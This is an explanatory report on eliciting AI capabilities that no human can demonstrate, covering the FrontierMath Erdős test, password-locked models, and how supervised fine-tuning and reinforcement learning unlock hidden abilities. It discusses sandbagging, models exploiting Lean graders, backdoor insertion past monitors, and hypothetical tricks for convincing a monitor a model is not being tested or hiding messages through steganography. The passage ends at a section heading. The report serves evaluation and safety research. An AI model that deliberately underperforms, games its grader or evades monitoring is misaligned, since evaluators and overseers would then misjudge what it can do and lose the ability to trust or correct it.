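# Eliciting AI capabilities that no human can demonstrate, and the exploration problem in reinforcement learning

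## What eliciting a capability means and how the result can mislead

Capability elicitation means finding the best performance an AI model can give on a task. A model's first answer to a plain question is a poor measure of this, because the model may do far better with clearer instructions, software tools, several tries or a little extra training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques helped about as much as five to twenty times more training compute. Testers who look for dangerous abilities depend on elicitation, since weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For most tasks, they can have a human expert show the model what a good answer looks like, but no one can do this for a task that no person has ever managed.

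Open mathematical problems are tasks of this kind. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) collected 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular and that nobody had settled by August 2026. They gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Four of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, produced no accepted proof in a total of 272 attempts. The natural conclusion is that these models cannot do mathematics at this level.

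The fifth model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gives some reason to hesitate. In the scored run, Astra disproved problem 74 and proved problem 126. It also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but that attempt cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom counted it as a failure. They then ran Astra again on most of the list, less systematically and with bigger budgets. Overall, Astra solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. The successful attempt at 548 cost $363. Astra's failed attempt at the same problem in the scored run used more than $540, because the test software was metering Astra at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices. So a lack of money does not explain that failure. The set-up may have differed between the two attempts, or Astra may just have tried the wrong approach in the failed one.

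Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and settled none of them. Some of those 56 have since been settled. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together settled 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Those 17 therefore had solutions to find, but this does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have found one.

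### The parts of a test

A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from a set of probabilities, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. The prompt is the text that the user supplies. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. In the Erdős test, a rollout could last three days and include running code and searching an offline library of papers. The grader is whatever scores the rollout. In that test, the grader was Comparator, a program that checks proofs written in Lean (a programming language for mathematics) and gives credit only for a complete proof or disproof.

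Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done well. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces rollouts, the grader scores them, and training makes rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to supply demonstrations.

Evaluators who allow several attempts often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

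$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose Astra's true success rate on problem 548 is one in three, though three attempts are too few to establish this. Then pass@1 is 33%, pass@3 is about 70%, and an evaluator who allows only one attempt will miss the capability two times out of three.

### What it takes to have a capability

The word "can" runs several things together. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, pull them apart with three definitions, which they offer as informal because they know of no rigorous account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or an auditor if such a prompt exists and that party does not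 know it. (Their experiments create this situation on purpose, with a password as the missing piece of the prompt.)

The definition depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable". Their example is the translation of single French words into English. It is reasonable for a prompt to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not for it to include a French–English dictionary, because that effectively provides the capability being tested. Any model that can look up a word in its prompt would pass, so the test would measure that ability instead of translation.

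Real prompts can be harder to classify. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model that it had set to work on about 4,000 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the prompt told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. This encourages the model but contains no mathematics, so it easily passes Greenblatt and colleagues' test. A case from August is less clear. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, a commentator said that Sol and Fable had also proved one of the results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If the commentator is right, those models may well have already had a capability that went unnoticed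 because nobody had asked them the question. But whoever asked it in August already knew that an AI system could solve the problem, and so that it was worth pursuing, which is some help, though far less than a dictionary.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty in a worse form, because training data can also serve as a dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only prompts in their definition. They accept that this leaves out capabilities that anyone with access to the model's weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. An evaluator who elicits capabilities by fine-tuning still has to decide whether the training uncovered an ability or created it.

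Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what the model could practically produce before training, given a finite number of attempts. Training elicits a capability when it increases the frequency of behaviour the model could already produce, and creates one when it makes new behaviour practically achievable. Either supervised fine-tuning or RL may create capabilities. On this view, a behaviour that doesn't appear in a single attempt can still count as one the model could already produce if it appears among many attempts.

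A dormant ability and an absent one can look the same from the outside before any training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, and distinguish the two by how much the model has to take in before it improves. In the French example, ten worked examples are enough to convey that the reply should be one English word and nothing else, but they cannot teach the English for thousands of other words. So if the model then correctly translates words that were not among the ten, it almost certainly knew them already.

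Donoway and colleagues turn this into a quantity, the excess description length (EDL). Let ℓ be the loss on a training example: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer just before it trained on that example. Let *L* be the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. Over *n* training examples,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L \right).$$

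The sum measures how much information of general use the training wrote into the model, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A large jump in performance for very few bits suggests that the training elicited a capability the model already had. *Bits That Count* reports that when a capability is already there, a few bits in a single example can in many cases unlock a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. So small a change is unlikely to have taught the model very much.

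EDL requires the right answers because it adds up how badly the model predicted them. For a task that nobody has done, the evaluator has neither demonstrations nor the right answers needed to compute EDL.

### Kinds of capability evaluation

How much an evaluator can do about this depends on what training the task allows. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, sorts behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs alone, according to the training that comes before them. His question is what one has to assume about the model in order to trust the result. (A capability evaluation, in his usage, asks whether a model could do a task if it were trying to.)

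Most evaluations at the time of his essay tested the model without fine-tuning it on the task, as the Erdős test does. Such an evaluation can be trusted only if the model is not gaming the test, because no training penalizes wrong answers.

An evaluation with RL fine-tuning first trains the model on the task, using rewards, and then measures how well it does. In Hubinger's example, a model learns in a sandbox to start cloud computers and train other models on them. This method assumes that the model does not avoid succeeding during training, which would leave RL nothing to reward.

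The remaining kind of fine-tuning, which Hubinger calls i.i.d. ("independently and identically distributed") fine-tuning, uses data from the same distribution as the test. An evaluator might write a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. Hubinger trusts this design the most. It fails only if the model can interfere with how training changes it, which he thinks would be very hard.

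The i.i.d. design is more robust, but Hubinger says a reason to choose RL is that it works for tasks "that you know how to evaluate but not generate". Someone who can reliably score attempts can provide a reward even if they can't write a good answer to train on. For example, no one could have written a training set of solutions to the Erdős conjectures in August 2026, but Comparator could score any attempted proof. However, RL on GPT-5.6 Sol would have started from 68 failed rollouts, with nothing to reinforce.

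Clymer (2025), in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, is less worried about models that meddle with their training than about dull causes, for instance a model that works best by inhuman strategies and does worse when it copies people. He also asks more of the result. A capability evaluation, by his definition, produces a number that is an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some risk metric in a particular deployment. It takes four steps:

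1. The developer picks the risk metric, say the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code in a month.
2. The developer builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, such as a set of programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past a monitor.
3. The developer elicits the best performance on the proxy that the model can give.
4. The developer extrapolates from the proxy to a bound on the original metric.

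Elicitation is the difficult step because a test result by itself gives only a *lower* bound on what a model can do. If a model inserts four backdoors under the best prompt anyone has found, it can insert at least four. To claim an upper bound, whether four or some higher number, the developer has to argue that neither a cleverer user nor some circumstance of the deployment would draw out more than that.

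### Why successes and failures weigh differently

The gap between "at least" and "at most" comes from what "can" means. A model can do a task if some reasonable combination of prompt, budget and number of attempts leads to success, so one success is enough to prove it. Proving that the model can't do the task would require showing that every such combination fails, and nobody can try them all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI systems' recent contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof", the mathematical term for a proof that at least one example exists.

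The success has to be genuine. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that the model had actually found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems. Bloom, who later chose the 68 conjectures, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The episode was good evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but no evidence that it could solve unsolved Erdős problems.

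A model can also succeed by luck. A blind guess gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of success before a task counts as one that the model can stably do. Luck hardly matters for a Lean proof of an open conjecture, because nobody produces one by guessing. But proving one conjecture may not show that a model can prove others like it. Astra proved problem 126 in all four of its attempts, so it can clearly prove that one, but it never settled 63 of the other conjectures. It would be a stretch to say that Astra exhibits, in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, the capability to settle Erdős problems of this difficulty.

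A model can fail a test item for many reasons besides lacking the capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists a glitch in generation, ambiguous wording and an error in reading off the answer among them, and treats a single failed item as too little for a diagnosis. More attempts help with the glitch, but not with ambiguous wording, which affects every attempt, or with a model that underperforms on purpose. Past cases also give reason not to take failure at face value. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Failures start to count against a capability only when the evaluator has separate grounds for thinking that the elicitation would have found it.

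Elicitation can therefore go wrong in two directions. In a false negative, the model appears to lack a capability it has. On tasks beyond human ability, this can happen because evaluators have no demonstrations and so cannot use supervised fine-tuning to bring the ability out. It can also happen because the model rarely succeeds, so a handful of attempts will probably include no success for RL to strengthen. Grading may also fail to credit correct work. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its prose proof ran to 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the later Lean version at 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that could be cited in the prose proof. A model that found a similar argument within its $300 budget but used up the rest translating it into Lean, without finishing, would score zero.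 Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

A false positive is a result that suggests the model has a capability it lacks, and the main cause is the model exploiting the grader. For example, a Lean submission can redefine a term in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivially true, and a checker that misses the change would accept the proof. Comparator blocks this by requiring every definition to match a trusted copy, but most graders are much easier to fool.

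The evaluator sees only which column of this table a result falls in, and has to work out the row.

| | The elicitation finds success | The elicitation finds only failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the capability** | True positive | False negative. Causes: missing demonstrations; success too rare to find or reinforce; a grader that misses correct work |
| **The model lacks the capability** | False positive. Cause: an exploited grader (or, as with GPT-5 in 2025, an answer that someone else had already published) | True negative |

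## Why human demonstrations fail for tasks beyond human ability

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first method to try when someone can write good example answers. But it trains the model to imitate those answers, which pulls the model towards the writer's level even if it could have done better. This becomes a problem well before tasks are too hard for any human.

### What imitation training rewards

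Imitation training goes through the demonstrator's answer one fragment, or token, at a time. At each point, it adjusts the model so that the token the demonstrator actually wrote becomes more probable, given the prompt and the answer so far. For an answer of *T* tokens, training tries to lower the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\left(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\right),$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's first token, $p_2$ the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the answer is right. If the demonstrator writes that 7 × 8 = 54, training makes "54" more likely, and a model that was nearly certain of "56" incurs a large loss.

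Averaged over many demonstrations, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\text{average loss} = H(d) + \text{KL}(d \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, the entropy of the demonstrator *d*, measures how unpredictable the demonstrator's answers are, and training can't change it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities *p* are from the demonstrator's, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. The ideal result of imitation training is therefore a copy of the demonstrator, mistakes included, which solves 60% of the problems if the demonstrator does.

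A model that imitates a demonstrator can exceed this ceiling only if the demonstrator's errors are random. Suppose the demonstrator can do every problem but slips on 40% of attempts, in a different way each time. A perfect copy gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every problem, so always taking its most probable answer yields a perfect score. On tasks beyond human ability, though, demonstrators mostly fail because the problems are too hard. If they get the same 40% of problems wrong every time, the copy's most probable answers to those problems are wrong too.

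### What good demonstrations can do

The best evidence on imitation comes from password-locked models, where the experimenters know that the capability is there. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They used the same imitation loss, so the locking is also an example of the ceiling, with a strong model performing like a weak one because it learned to copy it. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations without the password and compared the results with the score the models get when given the password.

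| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations used to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH, competition mathematics (12,500 problems) | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the error in a piece of code (3,726 cases) | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations of errors it had inserted itself |
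| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects (15,439 questions) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written response is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. An MMLU answer is one letter out of four, which carries at most two bits of information, and the weak model might have picked the same letter by luck, but a page of competent code looks very unlike anything Pythia-1B would write. With enough demonstrations, the models came close to their known ceiling on everything except the code explanations.

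As in the French example, one demonstration can show a model which kind of answer is wanted but can't teach it the skill. The result calls for some caution because the researchers had specifically trained the good behaviour into these models, which probably made it easier to bring back than a capability they hadn't trained. They expect their findings to apply less to accidental failures of elicitation than to sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

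Fine-tuning might remove the lock easily only because fine-tuning produced it. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models of 18 million parameters on the toy task of applying simple functions in sequence, and locked some of them from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as the ones locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

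### No demonstration to copy

An open conjecture has no known proof to imitate, but an evaluator may still have demonstrations for easier tasks of the same kind, and these can help. In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on the others. In mathematics, demonstrations at one level of difficulty unlocked the other levels about as well as a sample from all levels did. Demonstrations also carried over between code and mathematics in a model locked on both, and the unlocking spread even when each domain had its own password. Results on MMLU were less consistent across subjects.

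This suggests fine-tuning a model on proofs of solved problems to test whether it can settle open ones. If the model has been answering carelessly or in the wrong format, a few good proofs might fix that on both. But the locked policy in the experiment could already solve the hard problems, so one general change in behaviour was enough. An open conjecture may need an idea that appears in none of the demonstrations, and the experiment gives no reason to think that training on easier proofs would lead the model to produce it.

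Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, describes a similar gap for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, one of which is collusion with another AI system. If the model sandbags only on collusion, training on the first five tasks may do nothing to stop it. The usual defence of a random split, that anything in the test half will also show up in the training half, requires far more than ten tasks.

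People can demonstrate some tasks, but only very slowly. Clymer points out that a person can spend a week constructing an action that an AI agent generates in five minutes, so people may be able to keep up with models that are moderately better than they are. But if each demonstration takes a week, an evaluator will have only a handful. The password experiments suggest that a handful is enough for a task with long answers, provided that the model already has the capability and that it is about as easy to recover as a password-locked one.

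### Demonstrators weaker than the model

The evaluator's situation is more awkward when demonstrations exist but are worse than the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models then outperformed Llama-7B but remained below their own best performance, often far below, and adding demonstrations did not close the gap.

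The evaluator gets no warning of this, because the score rises during training and then levels off, just as it would if the model had reached the limit of its ability. The experimenters had the password, which is the only reason they knew the model could do better. They say their finding weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tested for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

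Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked models probably beat Llama-7B because of weak-to-strong generalisation, an idea from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. A strong model trained by a weaker supervisor can end up better than the supervisor, which could help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The locked models may have found it too hard to copy all of Llama-7B's errors, so they learned the better part of its behaviour and only some of the rest. But Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that this is an unreliable way to measure a capability, since the gain comes from imperfect copying and stops well short of the ceiling. They also checked whether weaker demonstrations work better partway through training, before the model has copied them as closely as it can. They found this in only one case, in mathematics, and the effect was small. A later approach drops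 the weaker supervisor and trains the model on its own consistent labels.

Some of the improvement may not come from the content of the demonstrations. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from the model they already imitated, which should have changed nothing. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so almost any training seems to weaken the lock slightly. The researchers estimate that this effect accounts for only a small part of their main results.

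The claim that weak demonstrations suffice is therefore too strong. They can get a model to make a serious attempt at a task and help reinforcement learning get started, but a model trained on them may still score far below its ability.

### Strategies that people don't use

A demonstration can be excellent human work and still be bad for the model to copy. Clymer's example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that both AI agents and human experts have attempted. The problems come with a function that scores a solution in progress. The AI agents called it about eight times as often as the people did. This makes sense if the agent can produce a new version much faster than a person can: trying many things and checking each one is a good strategy when trying is cheap. An agent that learned from recordings of the experts would learn to check less and might well do worse.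 (Clymer doesn't report anyone trying this, so the size of the loss is unknown.)

Models and people also know different things. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up. A model that faithfully imitated a human programmer would look up things it already knows.

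Human demonstrations can fail even when a model isn't better than people overall. Clymer imagines a model that recognises the author of an anonymous social media account by its style, and uses this to convince a monitoring system that it is not in a test. A human tester in a hurry is unlikely to find a similar fact, so demonstrations would probably not include that trick. Demonstrating steganography, or hiding messages in innocent-looking text, is also difficult. There are many ways to do it, and a model may be much better at some than at others. People may not be able to guess which, so even a tester with unlimited time might not know what to demonstrate. Reinforcement learning avoids the guessing by letting the model look for its own strategies, if the search succeeds.

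### Demonstrations the model cannot fit

Explaining errors in code was the one task where good demonstrations left the locked model well short of its ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to break working programs and explain what it had broken, and they counted a model's explanation as correct if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's. Training on GPT-4's explanations improved the locked model quickly at first, but then progress stopped. Training instead on explanations from the strong model whose behaviour they had locked away brought the locked model very close to the ceiling.

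They give two likely reasons. The locked model may have been unable to fit GPT-4's explanations well. The strong model also got part of its skill from reinforcement learning, which worked better on this task than imitating GPT-4. Either way, the demonstrations that worked were samples of the model performing at its best. An evaluator facing a real hidden capability can't use such samples, because producing them requires having already elicited the capability.

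Clymer also considers skills that developers may be unable to train directly. A future model with a running memory might learn from experience over a few days, and this ability might happen to extend to a month. The standard methods for training such models have trouble converging over very long sequences, so the developer might be unable to train month-long learning even with a perfect record of what it looks like. If the model chose to underperform, fine-tuning might not fix it. This is speculation about a kind of model that may never matter much, but it shows that a capability can exist without a practical way to train for it.

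During training, the model predicts the next token of somebody else's text, but in the test it continues its own. Clymer relays a concern from Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password study, that a sandbagging model could tell the two apart, so it could imitate the demonstrations well in training and still do badly in the test. Roger suggests inserting human completions into the model's own answers at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whether the next token will be a person's. Clymer adds that a developer could watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

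### Models that are harder to unlock

A simple password lock may be too easy a test of elicitation methods. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues built locked models that are harder to unlock using circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing instead of just training it to give weaker answers. They tested both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems.

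For the multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the hidden knowledge in both kinds of model. The techniques that worked were putting solved examples in the prompt and prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, didn't work. Programming ability was much harder to recover, and in the circuit-broken models only fine-tuning worked, either on good demonstrations or on examples that train the model to stop refusing requests. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on good demonstrations where possible, and anti-refusal training otherwise. Anti-refusal training may be useful for tasks beyond human ability because nobody has to demonstrate the task, but it can only help if the model already has an ability it isn't showing.

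A later paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), contradicts the earlier finding that steering fails on multiple-choice questions. It tests a method that, like steering, works on the model's internal signals. The method matched fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 94% and 99% of the missing performance for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. The paper still describes fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes the model's weights.

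Supervised fine-tuning may not reliably elicit hidden capabilities, even for someone with access to the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (August 2026) takes for granted that it does, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) compares several methods on Mistral models and reports mixed results. With a password-locked base model, fine-tuning all the weights gave an average accuracy of 28%, plus or minus 17 points over five trials, while putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58%. With the circuit-broken version, fine-tuning gave 58% and the five examples gave 27%.

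The November paper's figures are weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the paper promotes a rival method and fine-tuning can go wrong simply because of poor settings. But they do show that a fine-tuning run can miss a capability that five examples in a prompt would have brought out, and that the lock meant to be tougher can be easier for fine-tuning to undo. An evaluator would do better to try several methods and keep the best score than to rely on one.

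### Human reference points run out as well

Human performance gives evaluators not only training data but also an idea of how hard a task is, which helps them spot suspicious failures. Clymer notes that language models tend to do worse on harder problems, so a model that solves difficult tasks and then fails an easy one of the same kind may be sandbagging. This argument depends on knowing which tasks are hard. Clymer has no idea, for example, how well a model should do at altering its own internal signals to fool a detector, so perhaps nobody would notice if a model sandbagged on that task.

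The best-known scale of this kind is METR's, which rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR says it usually pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

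For the longest tasks, METR mostly hasn't been able to do this. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the 14 before, and the rest are estimates. Even the larger collection soon became too easy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, calls it "nearly saturated" and says METR needs even longer tasks. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

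*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, finds that the rate of progress is much more robust than the horizons themselves. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For some tasks, no human attempt succeeded, so METR had to use a rough estimate. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also the stronger ones, even the doubling time could be affected, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

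When a person fails at a task, it doesn't always mean they couldn't do it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR plays down its data on how reliably people complete tasks, because the participants had little incentive to finish the long ones. Some of them may have been able to do the task but stopped trying. Evaluators have the same problem interpreting a model's failures.

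METR published a new round of tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR estimates the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Measuring those times directly would be slow and expensive. For a month-long task, each attempt would take a skilled professional a month, and METR would need several successful attempts to get a decent average.

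## How reinforcement learning draws out a capability without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a grader, so an evaluator can use it when nobody can demonstrate the task. A model trained this way can become better than anyone who could have taught it, but training can only build on behavior the model already produces at least occasionally.

### One training step

Take a single problem that the model gets right about one time in eight. The model generates a group of rollouts from the same prompt, say eight of them, and the grader scores each one 1 or 0. Training then subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's own score, which gives the rollout's advantage:

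$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the score of rollout *i* and *G* is the number of rollouts in the group. If one of the eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125.

Finally, training adjusts the model to lower the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log p(y_i \mid x),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole rollout $y_i$ given the prompt *x*. This is the imitation loss with two changes. The model's own rollouts replace the demonstrator's answer, and each rollout has a weight. A positive weight makes a rollout more likely, just as imitation would, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The weights in a group always add up to zero, so the seven failures together count exactly as much as the one success.

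| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total weight on the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A success has a large effect when the model rarely solves the problem and a very small one when it nearly always does. The group as a whole has the most effect when half of its rollouts succeed. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the step changes nothing.

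Weighting rollouts by their scores works because of a convenient piece of calculus. The model's success rate on the problem is the total probability of all the rollouts that would score 1, or $\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. The gradient of this sum is the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise the success rate fastest, and it equals

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

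The right-hand side is an average over the model's own rollouts, so we can estimate it by generating a few rollouts and grading them. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the direction of the average, and it usually makes the estimate less noisy. The grader only has to return a number for each rollout, by any method, so a proof checker that can't find proofs itself is good enough.

The same advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if a successful proof includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely along with everything else. This mostly evens out over many rollouts, since pointless detours turn up in failures too, but learning is slow as a result. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, even if the rollout took three days, whereas a demonstration shows the model what to write at every step.

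### Expert iteration

A simpler method, expert iteration, does not use advantages. The model attempts a set of problems, the evaluator keeps the best attempts, and the model trains on them as if they were demonstrations. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. The kept attempts have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, so training never directly makes a failure less likely.

Greenblatt and colleagues used expert iteration on their password-locked models. In each round, the model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, and they kept the best 64 attempts, choosing at random among equal scores. (They also tried keeping 16 or 256, and 64 worked best for the same amount of computing.)

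If the model gets 1% of the problems right, it produces about six correct answers, which are all kept, and 58 randomly chosen wrong answers fill the remaining places. About 10% of the 64 attempts are then correct, ten times the model's own success rate. The wrong answers do little harm because they are what the model would have written anyway. If the model could match that 10% on the next 640 problems, it would produce about 64 correct answers, and nearly everything it trained on from then on would be right. Real training is much slower, since six correct answers don't usually teach a model to solve 10% of new problems, but the method can still start from a very low success rate.

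### Unlocking models with rewards alone

In the second half of their study, Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that nobody could write good demonstrations but that somebody could recognise a correct answer. Expert iteration was one of several methods they tried under this assumption. Each locked model started out imitating a much weaker model, and the only feedback was a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They ran expert iteration for 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 graded attempts.

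They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same problem and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The model answered each of 1,100 problems twice, and training used only the pairs whose scores differed. A model that is right one time in eight produces such a pair on about 22% of problems. Plain DPO took every pair from the original locked model, while iterated DPO had the model write new pairs after each round of training, for 12 rounds and 26,400 attempts in all. The researchers also tried proximal policy optimisation, a more elaborate standard algorithm, but found it hard to get working.

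As a baseline, they collected the same number of attempts from the weak model, filtered them in the same way, and trained the locked model on the best ones. This shows how much filtering alone can achieve if the model never learns from its own improved attempts.

On writing code and explaining errors in code, expert iteration and iterated DPO, which both keep sampling from the model as it improves, recovered most of the hidden performance. The locked models started at roughly the level of Pythia-1B and ended well above what demonstrations from Pythia-1B could have offered. Training them to imitate the somewhat better Llama-7B had often left them far below their best. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that simple RL can often elicit better answers than the best demonstrations available. Each run took only about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with about one hour for supervised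 fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning worked less well on competition mathematics. Pythia-1B is very bad at it, so a locked model that imitates Pythia-1B seldom produces a good solution to reinforce. The choice of problems may also have made some difference, because the researchers removed the hardest coding problems and any that GPT-4 couldn't solve, but kept all 12,500 mathematics problems.

In the most extreme version, the locked model learned to draw its tokens from one fixed random distribution, which produces gibberish. RL could not unlock these models, except for one that rose above chance after its first round of DPO. The researchers call this result very surprising and suspect it happened because almost any training seems to loosen the lock slightly.

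Demonstrations, however, unlocked the gibberish models with only slightly more examples than usual. An evaluator who had only RL would have missed the capability, a clear false negative.

A few variations made less difference:

- Some models were strong on problems in English and weak on the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. They had never seen a correct answer in the Spanish format, but RL on the Spanish problems worked about as well as RL did on models with an ordinary password.
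- Graded scores, in place of 0 or 1, sped up training slightly. On code, performance eventually got worse, because the graded score came from another model's opinion of the answer and the highest-rated code was not always correct.
- A short round of imitating a middling model before RL often led to high scores in fewer steps.

### How far the result carries over

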